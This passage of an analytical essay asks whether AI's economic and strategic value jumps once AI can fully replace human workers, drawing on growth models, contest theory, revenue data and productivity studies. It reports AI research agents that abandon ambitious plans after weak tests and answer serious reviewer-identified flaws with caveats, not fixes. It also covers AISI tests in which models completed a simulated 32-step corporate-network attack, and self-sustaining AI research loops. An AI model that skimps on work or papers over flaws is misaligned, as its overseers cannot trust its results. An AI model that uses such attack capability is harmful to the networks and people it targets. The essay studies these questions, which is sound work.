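If displaced workers stop working, premises 2 and 3 hold for the whole economy. Automating 99.9 per cent of tasks raises output 19-fold, and automating the last thousandth raises it another 52-fold. If displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, automating the last thousandth adds nothing, because those tasks already have 1,000 times as many people as before and produce as much as machines would. So the argument for a leap in total output is strongest if the last human tasks need rare talent or many years of training.

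Even if nobody can move, output doesn't jump unless machines go straight from being useless at the last tasks to being 1,000 times as productive as people. If machines improve smoothly, firms start using them when they cost the same as people, and the switch itself adds nothing to output. Suppose machines begin at human level in the last tasks and double their output there every year. Total output would rise from 19 to 39, 77, 154 and about 300 over the next four years. That would be an extraordinary boom, but output would bend sharply upward rather than jump.

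### Factories, land and energy

I assumed above that there are always enough machines, which is optimistic.

AI that could do everything people do would still need buildings, vehicles and power stations. Labour earns about two-thirds of national income, so if σ is 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that unlimited AI labour would raise output by only about 60 per cent, a factor of 3^(0.3/0.7), until firms built more capital.

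Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that AI workers might multiply much faster than the equipment they need. The world's supply of computing power routinely doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. Land and energy could become the limits later, since investment can't create more land. Epoch AI also expects AI to help build infrastructure and speed up research, which would loosen these limits for a while.

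The biggest gains might come years after AI can do every job. The delay would depend on how fast AI and robots could build factories and power stations.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over more tasks. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines quickly and people slowly. As machines improve, firms use them for more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

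In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, with machines' productivity growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent.

In the second case, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the difference has been 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In the model, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless there are essential tasks that only people can ever do, meaning that growth accelerates so fast that the equations have no finite answer after that date. In reality, something outside the model, such as an energy shortage, would limit growth first.

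The two futures differ so much because of how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number, Φ. In the long run, each 1 per cent of growth in total output, and so in research spending, raises output per person by Φ per cent. If output per person grows at a rate g and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, then

g = Φ × (g + 1%)

In the first simulation, Φ is 0.95, so growth very slowly approaches 19 per cent a year. In the second, Φ is 2.06, so each round of growth sets off a larger one and growth explodes. These values apply if the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

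Jones and Tonetti also try two other endings. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at a task. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes even in the first simulation. But in that simulation the three endings look the same for the first 75 years, so for most of a century nobody could tell from growth figures whether full automation was coming.

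The figures have changed over time. In an earlier version, Jones and Tonetti put output 19 per cent above trend by 2060, instead of 13 per cent. The blogger Bayesian Investor describes a version with a σ of 0.2, in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The slides for a talk Jones gave in May 2026 also include that growth figure. A lower σ alone would slow growth, so other assumptions must have changed too. In every version, growth accelerates slowly if AI continues past patterns.

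### Why weak links both help and hurt the argument

Weak links support premise 2, because better machines add little while people still do some essential tasks. In the example where displaced workers stop working, automating the first half of all tasks raises output by about a third, and most of the gain comes when the last tasks are automated.

In Jones and Tonetti's second simulation, growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links, which takes about 40 years. Machines catch up with people at different times on different tasks, and each remaining task holds back the gains from all the others. Total output would leap only if machines took over the last tasks at almost the same time.

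The simulations can't show how likely that is, because Jones and Tonetti assume that machines improve smoothly and that the difficulty of automation changes smoothly from one task to the next. A single AI system that suddenly learned to do all the remaining tasks would break that assumption, but this would be a jump in capability. The simulations are evidence about how long the rise might take if premise 1 is true.

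### Objections to the slow forecasts

Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and that the speed of automation matters more. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people did about 19 per cent of tasks in 2023. Whatever the value of σ, if machines took over 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, as they recently have in American business, the human share would take about 170 years to fall to 1 per cent. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 per cent it would take about 70 years, and at 25 per cent about ten.

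He expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. One of his reasons is METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, a trend he expects to extend to physical work. He also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can transfer what it learns from one task to another.

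The data are old for this purpose, but his forecast extrapolates far beyond METR's results, since AI does worse on messy work even at a computer. Jones's slides give self-driving cars as an example of slow progress, more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a robot car race in 2005. The disagreement is mainly about when robots will be good enough, which economic theory can't settle.

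The slow forecast also depends on ChatGPT's judgements about past automation. Based on those judgements, machines' productivity in American business grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, and the first simulation relies on that figure. If ChatGPT overestimated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions the model's assumption that new ideas improve machines across all tasks. Companies have strong incentives to work on the tasks that hold everything else back. If one remaining task were limiting a $100 trillion economy, whoever automated it could make a fortune. That incentive should shorten the wait for the last weak links to be automated, although they may have remained because they are hard to automate.

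Coey also suggests treating AI as a separate stock of digital workers that grows with investment. If digital workers could do all the tasks people do, slow growth in human labour would no longer hold the economy back. Output might then rise much as it does in Christiano's example, at least until factories and energy ran short. If they could do only some tasks, the weak links would remain.

He also objects to Jones and Tonetti's assumption that a better machine doesn't make a person any better at a task she still does herself. An electrician might rewire a house faster if AI could identify the old circuits from a photograph. AI could then strengthen a weak link before it could take over the task. That would raise the value of partial automation, so it counts against premise 2 even though it makes faster growth more likely.

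Coey also doubts that estimates based on the past 40 years or more still apply, since AI may change how efficiently research turns effort into ideas. He concedes that it is much easier to suggest such changes than to model them. His list can't be used to estimate how much faster growth would be.

People may also find new ways to produce things that avoid a bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti deal with this by defining tasks broadly. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Their model treats the tractor as a new way to do an old task, so it counts as an improvement in the machines that do that task. They also explored a version in which people invent new kinds of goods, and report that many of its predictions were the same.

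This answer works well for tilling, but it makes the list of tasks hard to pin down. For example, email makes delivering a letter unnecessary for many messages, but if the task is defined as getting a message to someone, email is just a better way to do it. A broader definition allows more ways around a bottleneck and makes it less certain that a σ estimated from existing methods will apply to new ones.

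Some economists think people will always have essential work to do. In KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*, Benjamin Jones argues from the history of innovation that automation never takes over everything and keeps creating bottlenecks that only people can deal with. If he is right, the economy never reaches full replacement, so the explosion in the simulations never happens. But no earlier machine had the potential to do every human task, so history can't rule out that AI will be different.

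Charles Jones warns that weak links may bring forward the dangers of AI even while they delay its benefits. Production requires every link in the chain to hold, so an attacker can do damage by breaking just one. Someone with an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might be able to hack the financial system long before AI could do most other jobs.

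## Strategic value: contests and self-reinforcing research

Someone who wants to hack the financial system needs to beat the people who defend it and finish the attack, regardless of how much AI adds to total output. Payoff thresholds are more plausible here than in ordinary work. A firm can use an AI that is slightly worse than its staff by having someone check the results, but narrowly losing a war or completing most of an attack may be worth nothing.

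### What a small lead is worth

Economists model such rivalries with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the strengths of the two sides into a probability of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, examines the usual one. If the sides have strengths x and y, the first side wins with probability

x^m / (x^m + y^m)

A side's strength is its resources, such as money, soldiers or computing power, multiplied by how effectively it uses them, so better AI makes a side stronger even if it spends no more. The exponent m measures how reliably the stronger side wins.

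| m | Chance of winning if the rival is 10% stronger | If the sides are equal | If the rival is the weaker side by the same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| 10 | 28% | 50% | 72% |
| 50 | 1% | 50% | 99% |

At m = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with a higher m "rich-rewarding", because the stronger side's chance of winning is greater than its share. At m = 50, moving from slightly weaker to slightly stronger takes a side from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory.

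Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that the formula holds if each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a certain kind of random factor, and the better performance wins. The more this factor varies, the lower m is, and as m approaches zero the contest becomes a lottery.

Luck matters less if a single prize goes to whoever wins most of many rounds. With a 10 per cent lead and m at 1, the stronger side wins each round only 52 per cent of the time but has a 93 per cent chance of winning most of 1,000 independent rounds. If each round has its own prize, as when two firms compete for 1,000 customers, the stronger side gets about 52 per cent of the prizes. A threshold therefore arises only if the sides can't share the prize.

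Hirshleifer thinks the formula suits battles on a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information. He suggests a different formula for cases where the weaker side can find refuge or the winner gets tired and distracted. It depends on the difference in strength, and gives a side with strength x a 1/(1 + e^(k(y − x))) chance of beating a side with strength y. A higher k makes the contest more decisive. Under this formula, the same percentage lead matters more as both sides grow. If k is 0.04, a side with a strength of 110 beats one with 100 about 60 per cent of the time, but 1,100 beats 1,000 about 98 per cent of the time. Rapid AI progress on both sides could therefore raise the leader's chance of winning even if its percentage lead stayed the same.

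### Why a close rival limits the leap

In both formulas, the critical point is the rival's strength rather than human ability, so AI that overtakes human staff produces a jump in value only if the rival still relies on people. Suppose a company and its rival both start at a strength of 100, and m is 10. If the company's AI doubles in strength to 200 while the rival stays at 100, the company's chance of winning rises from 50 to 99.9 per cent. If the rival has meanwhile reached 190, the company's chance rises to only 63 per cent.

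Several close rivals limit the leap further. Jia and colleagues extend the formula to several contestants by adding a term for each. At m = 10, a leader that is 10 per cent stronger than each of ten rivals wins only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent against just one of them. At m = 50, it still beats all ten 92 per cent of the time, so close rivals do little to limit the leap if the contest is decisive enough. The possibility of a draw also helps the weaker side, provided that a draw leaves things as they were.

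### Finishing an attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. A person would need an estimated 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

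If only a finished attack has value, a 38 per cent increase in the average number of steps completed raised the value from zero to a substantial amount. Most of that increase came from the three successful attempts. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6 did.

Ten attempts are too few to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't finish. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, a model that averages 16 steps would finish about one time in five, and would fail ten times in a row about 9 per cent of the time. This calculation is crude because real steps differ in difficulty, but the gap between the two models may be smaller than "first to finish" suggests.

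Anthropic also had a close rival in OpenAI. In AISI's follow-up tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Active defenders, who can also use AI, would turn the attack into a contest.

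The threshold also depends on how many chances an attacker gets. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success against a single target will probably fail, but one who can try ten equally weak targets, and would be content with any of them, has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. With a 10 per cent success rate per attempt, the chance is still 65 per cent.

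### Feedback loops and their critical strength

AI that helps with AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, because each advance helps to produce the next. Whether it does depends on how strong the feedback is, as in a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, after 100 generations there are about 370 if each neutron leads to 0.99 new ones on average, and about 2,700 if each leads to 1.01.

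At the critical value of 1, the growth rate goes from slightly negative to slightly positive, but the number of neutrons doesn't jump. After one generation, the two reactions contain 990 and 1,010 neutrons. After 1,000 generations, the first reaction has almost certainly died out and the second has about 21 million.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar condition for AI. They start from algorithmic efficiency, a component of Davidson's effective compute. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms. Let E be the percentage by which the yearly improvement in efficiency grows when efficiency is 1 per cent higher, with the number of researchers and computing power fixed.

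If efficiency doubles, the yearly improvement is 2^E times as large. If E is 0.5, the improvement is 1.4 times as large, so the growth rate falls by 29 per cent and growth slows towards zero. If E is 1, the growth rate stays the same. If E is 1.5, the growth rate rises by 41 per cent, and progress keeps accelerating without any more people or computers. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration". In a note for METR (2026), two of them explain that they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback and others only for fully autonomous growth.

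### Removing the last human

Cunningham and colleagues argue that even if AI does all the research, progress can slow down if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. They disagree with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Self-reinforcing research doesn't require full automation either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one used for epidemics. It is the amount by which better AI raises later research productivity, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and release, and divided by how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the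 next. The number can pass 1 while people still take part in the research, and no particular level of AI capability marks that point.

Still, replacing the last person could greatly strengthen the loop, for the same reason as in Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project would take a person 100 hours, and AI can do 90 hours of that work 100 times as fast, but only a person can do the other 10. The project then takes 10.9 hours, and doubling the AI's speed would make research only about 4 per cent faster. If AI takes over the last 10 hours of work at the same speed, the project takes one hour, and doubling the AI's speed doubles the speed of research.

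The rate of progress would then jump on the day the person left, although capability would only start growing faster from its existing level. If the person's part shrinks gradually, the jump shrinks too. With one hour of human work left, doubling the AI's speed makes research 33 per cent faster, and with six minutes left, 83 per cent faster.

Waiting for experiments can slow research just as waiting for a person can. If each project includes 10 hours of experiments that better AI can't shorten, doubling the AI's speed makes research only about 4 per cent faster, even after AI has replaced all the human workers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

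More money can buy more computers, which adds another feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the extra research that higher output pays for. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere make growth infinite within six years. The rise would be extremely steep, but it would still take years.

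### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI test results into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, so a given percentage increase in effort produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. They also estimate that the score rises by 6.5 points each time efficiency grows about 2.7-fold. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

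To see how much a point adds in practice, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration.

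The true figure may be lower, because the engineers' estimate is probably too high and their labour is only one part of research. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the latest models may add more per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is strengthening. One sign is OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

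The threshold of 15 per cent is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and their other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop has already reached its critical strength. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose", so the calibration is weak evidence that the loop is still below that strength.

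Acceleration might also be brief. If the code that runs on AI chips already reaches half of the chips' maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed, and progress then depends on parts of the system that AI may be worse at improving. Acceleration might also be limited to areas where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Progress in those areas could decide a contest over computer networks while most of the economy hardly changed.

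While acceleration lasts, it makes a lead in time more valuable. A developer that is three months ahead is 19 per cent stronger than its rival if AI doubles in strength every year, and 78 per cent stronger if it grows tenfold. With m at 10, this faster growth raises the leader's chance of winning from 85 to 99.7 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in power.

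Sharing ideas tends to reduce the leader's advantage. In Burtsev's model, labs can pass the critical strength together when none could alone. Suppose each advance at either of two labs leads to 0.7 further advances at the same lab and 0.4 at the other. Each advance then leads to 1.1 more in total, so the loop grows, but both labs benefit and the leader may gain little over its rival.

### Why smooth trends may not reassure

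*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues against taking comfort from smooth progress such as METR's time horizons. It draws an analogy to a nuclear reaction, which a little more uranium moves smoothly from just below the critical value to just above it, with very different results. It adds that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are, so people who wait until AI is slightly better than humans at everything may have very little time left.

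Burtsev's model partly supports this. Just above the critical value, an improvement's effects grow so slowly that they may look like ordinary progress. Fast progress can also come from spending more on research while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. A graph of test scores alone therefore can't show whether the loop is sustaining itself.

AI Impacts is more sceptical, because positive feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough for long enough to dominate the world. It said the argument would be stronger if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth. Davidson and colleagues' simulation has since suggested such growth, but Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for present-day AI does not.

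Smooth trends are less of a problem if people measure the feedback loop directly. Below its critical point, a nuclear reactor multiplies a steady supply of neutrons about tenfold when each neutron leads to an average of 0.9 others, and about a hundredfold at 0.99, so operators can see the threshold approaching. AI companies could similarly measure how much each new model speeds up their research. Cunningham and colleagues have published a list of the data needed, including the share of its research budget that each company spends on running AI.

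### What a true jump would need

In a contest, the probability of winning jumps at equal strength only if luck plays no part. Hirshleifer points out that this happens in Lanchester's equations of combat, in which the larger force always wins, and that the equations are the limit of the first formula as m goes to infinity.

A jump can also happen because a rival gives up. Under the formula based on differences, Hirshleifer shows that a contestant's best effort can suddenly drop to zero as its opponent gets stronger. Suppose k is 0.04, the prize is worth 200 to a defender, and each unit of strength costs the defender 1. As the attacker gets stronger, the defender's best choice is to stay about 44 units ahead, which keeps the attacker's chance of winning at 15 per cent. Once the attacker's strength passes about 125, the defender does better by spending nothing, and the attacker's chance jumps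 to 99 per cent. At that point the defender is equally well off either way, like the insurer when it drops its reviewer, but the attacker gains a great deal.

An operation with many steps becomes more reliable gradually as long as each step does. Its chance of success jumps only if an essential step suddenly goes from impossible to achievable, which would be a jump in capability, or if someone else's decision suddenly makes such a step easier, as when a defender stops monitoring the network.

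A feedback loop would need improvements to take effect without delay. In Burtsev's model, the effects of an improvement can grow in each development cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number, even with unlimited research effort. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and six months between generations of AI, the effects would grow at most 2.25-fold in a year.

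## How AI's value has moved with its capability, 2023 to 2026

If premises 2 and 3 are right, firms should gain little from AI in the years before full replacement, even as it improves on test after test, because people still do or check part of every job. The gains arrive together once firms no longer need those people. If Christiano and AI Impacts are right, each improvement adds some value, and there is no particular level of capability at which AI becomes valuable.

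AI can't yet do most jobs in full, so the record up to late 2026 mainly shows whether partial automation is worth little. Evidence about the jump in value from full automation has to come from the few projects that AI already completes on its own.

### Revenue and the Epoch index

Customers' payments to AI companies provide a long record of something close to value. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used, measures the capability of many models over several years. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models that don't do this have gained 6 points a year. In Epoch's tables, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167.

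OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects a recent period's revenue over a full year, grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

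The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, compared revenue with the index in an August 2026 update of its forecasts. It found that revenue at the leading AI company had grown about tenfold for every 15 points. If R₀ is the revenue at a score of c₀, the revenue at a score of c is then

R₀ × 10^((c − c₀)/15)

Each extra point brings in about 17 per cent more revenue across the range from 130 to 160, which is evidence against a payoff threshold there. But equal improvements have become worth far more in dollars as revenue has grown, since 17 per cent is about $170 million for a company with $1 billion in revenue and $11 billion for one with $65 billion.

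Revenue tracks the index less closely than the formula suggests. Any two things that grow steadily over the same years will show a stable ratio between their growth rates, even if neither causes the other. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years while the index rose by about 15 points a year, and those two trends alone would produce the AI Futures Project's figure. OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.3-fold in 2025, which works out at 9 per cent per point if the index rose by 14. The two companies' models have been close in ability, so capability can't explain much of the difference. The AI Futures Project itself expects Anthropic's growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, and warns that revenue may not be an exponential function of the index.

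The curve's apparent steepness also depends on how Epoch spaces its points. The AI Futures Project assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, so the same data would have a different shape on a graph of revenue against compute. A jump would appear on any sensible scale, but a rise that looks steep on one scale can look gradual on another.

Two possible signs of a break appeared in 2026. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter, or roughly tripled in three months, as Clubic reported in *It surprised us* (2026). At its usual pace, the index would have risen by 3.5 points in that time, and the tenfold-per-15-points rule predicts growth of only about 70 per cent for such a rise. Anthropic's models may have just become good enough for programmers to hand over whole tasks.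 But they may also have suddenly improved at such tasks in a way the index missed, in which case capability jumped too.

The other sign came from OpenAI's revenue. In mid-August, the Business Times reported a run rate above $40 billion in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. At the end of September, Axios put the figure near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. OpenAI had begun to release Astra between the two reports. A rise of up to 75 per cent in under seven weeks, with the index on its usual trend, would be the best evidence yet of a payoff threshold. However, Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the two outlets may have been measuring different things.

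### Why revenue is a poor measure of value

Revenue can change for reasons unrelated to AI's value. One reader of the AI Futures Project's forecast pointed out that if several companies sell equally good models, competition pushes prices down and customers keep most of the value. Another objected that much of the revenue in 2026 came from trial projects and from purchases financed by AI suppliers, but neither reader gave figures. Anthropic's revenue also rises when a customer switches from OpenAI, even though the switch creates no value.

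Shortages of computing power also distort the figures. Anthropic had planned its capacity for tenfold growth, so when demand grew faster, its sales depended partly on how much computing power it could get. The AI Futures Project adds that a company can raise its revenue by using more of its computers to serve customers and fewer for research. Outsiders can't check any of these numbers against audited accounts.

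The largest omission from revenue is what buyers gain but don't pay for. Suppose an accountant pays $200 a month for software that saves her ten hours a month, each worth $60. The supplier's revenue is $200, but the software is worth $600 to her. If a new version saves her 20 hours at the same price, its value doubles and revenue stays the same.

Revenue can also grow faster than usefulness. The blog Second Thoughts highlighted two results from the AI Futures Project's comparison of the *AI 2027* scenario with actual events. At the time of the comparison, AI companies' revenue was 80 per cent of what the scenario had predicted, but AI's boost to the speed of software research was only 17 per cent of the predicted level. Part of the research shortfall arises because the AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

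The amounts are still small relative to the whole economy. Even if Axios was right, OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $135 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of the $50 trillion that Davidson estimated the world pays for human work. If AI were worth five times what customers paid, the share would be 1.4 per cent. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the American economy, and seven showed no evidence of it as of May. Premise 2 predicts this, but one would expect the same of any useful technology that most firms have only just begun to adopt.

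The lab also found that an occupation's employment trend was related to how much people used AI to automate its tasks, but not to how much they used AI to help with them. This suggests that partial and full automation of a task affect workers differently, though it doesn't show which is worth more to employers.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

A closer test follows the same workers before and after they start using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check, and merging it adds the changes to the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests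 between January 2024 and April 2026.

The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start and other statistical methods gave smaller effects. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues consider the result an upper bound for the industry.

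Developers produced about 12 per cent more when they started using AI, and took about nine months to double their output. This looks more like a gradual gain from partial automation than a threshold, but the growth may have come from practice rather than better AI. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of three new Anthropic models but couldn't, because a made-up release date seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

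Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. At least one person reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and people left written comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

This closely resembles the case of the insurer whose reviewer checks only the riskier claims, except that the company may not have known which changes were risky. Over many months, it gradually withdrew human reviewers from about a fifth of its pull requests. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This suggests that obvious mistakes did not become more common, but it doesn't show whether the code was slowly becoming harder to maintain.

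He and colleagues' figures also show how far revenue can diverge from value. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of the extra spending came from developers switching from a rival tool, but Anthropic's revenue from the company clearly grew much faster than the company's output.

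The level of spending, by contrast, understates AI's value. If a developer costs the company $12,000 a month and pull requests are a fair measure of output, a 46 per cent increase in pull requests is worth about $5,500 a month, more than six times what the company paid for Claude Code. Revenue would then understate AI's value even while overstating how fast it was growing.

### From written code to finished software

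Pull requests are still an intermediate product, since users benefit only from released software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

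In a study of three generations of AI coding tools, autocomplete that suggests the next lines as the developer types raised the number of commits (recorded changes to the code) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But with all three, developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects, and the number of releases rose by only 30 per cent.

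Autocomplete increased releases by about 10 per cent, and agents that work alongside developers increased them by a further 20 per cent or so. Agents that work alone added many commits but accounted for almost none of the increase in releases, because people still had to review the code and decide what to release.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next is 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. At that value, if writing code made up half of a product's cost, an unlimited supply of free code would raise output by only 26 per cent. This is solid evidence of weak links in the kind of work where AI has advanced furthest.

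The additional software may also be worth less than existing software. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Releases of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release didn't increase in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps had almost no users. Either the additional apps are poor, or good ones take time to attract users. The data exclude software that companies build for themselves, which might be where AI helps most.

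These results support a weaker version of premise 2. Much of what AI produces goes to waste while people remain part of the process, but tools that were far from able to replace anyone still increased releases by 30 per cent.

Experiments on single tasks show a similar pattern. In early 2025, METR found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19 per cent slower. In a later version of the study (METR, 2026), returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less. METR thinks the true gains could be much larger, because the experiment had lost some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. Better tools seem to have turned a loss into a modest gain without coming close to fully replacing developers.

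### Competent engineering, rejected research

Programming might be a poor guide to jobs that require deciding what is worth doing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 each to spend on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

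The agents did all the engineering themselves. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the researchers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas much like the researchers' own, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their main budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again.

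Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered the question about errors expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents did not. Even well-informed people can misjudge which weakness will hold a system back, so it is hard to know how far away full replacement is.

A rejected paper is worth nothing as a publication, so by that standard doing most of the research was worth no more than doing none. The agents could still have been valuable assistants. The researchers praised the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting, and a scientist who chose the experiments herself could have benefited from the agents' engineering.

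The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew AI had written them. A trial on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Newer models may do better. According to the AI Futures Project, early results from a group called P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts at judging which research ideas will work, at least where the answer is easy to check.

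### Freelance projects from start to finish

The Remote Labor Index directly tests whether AI can fully replace human workers. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects cover 23 fields and more than 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 hours each. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their total price at $144,000, an average of $600 each.

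An AI agent has to complete each project alone. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. A nearly finished animation that an editor could fix in an hour gets no credit.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, later Anthropic models reached 4.2 per cent (Opus 4.6), 8.3 per cent (Opus 4.8) and 15.8 per cent (Fable 5). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder both put the best result at 16.1 per cent. By either figure, the best success rate had risen more than sixfold by July 2026.

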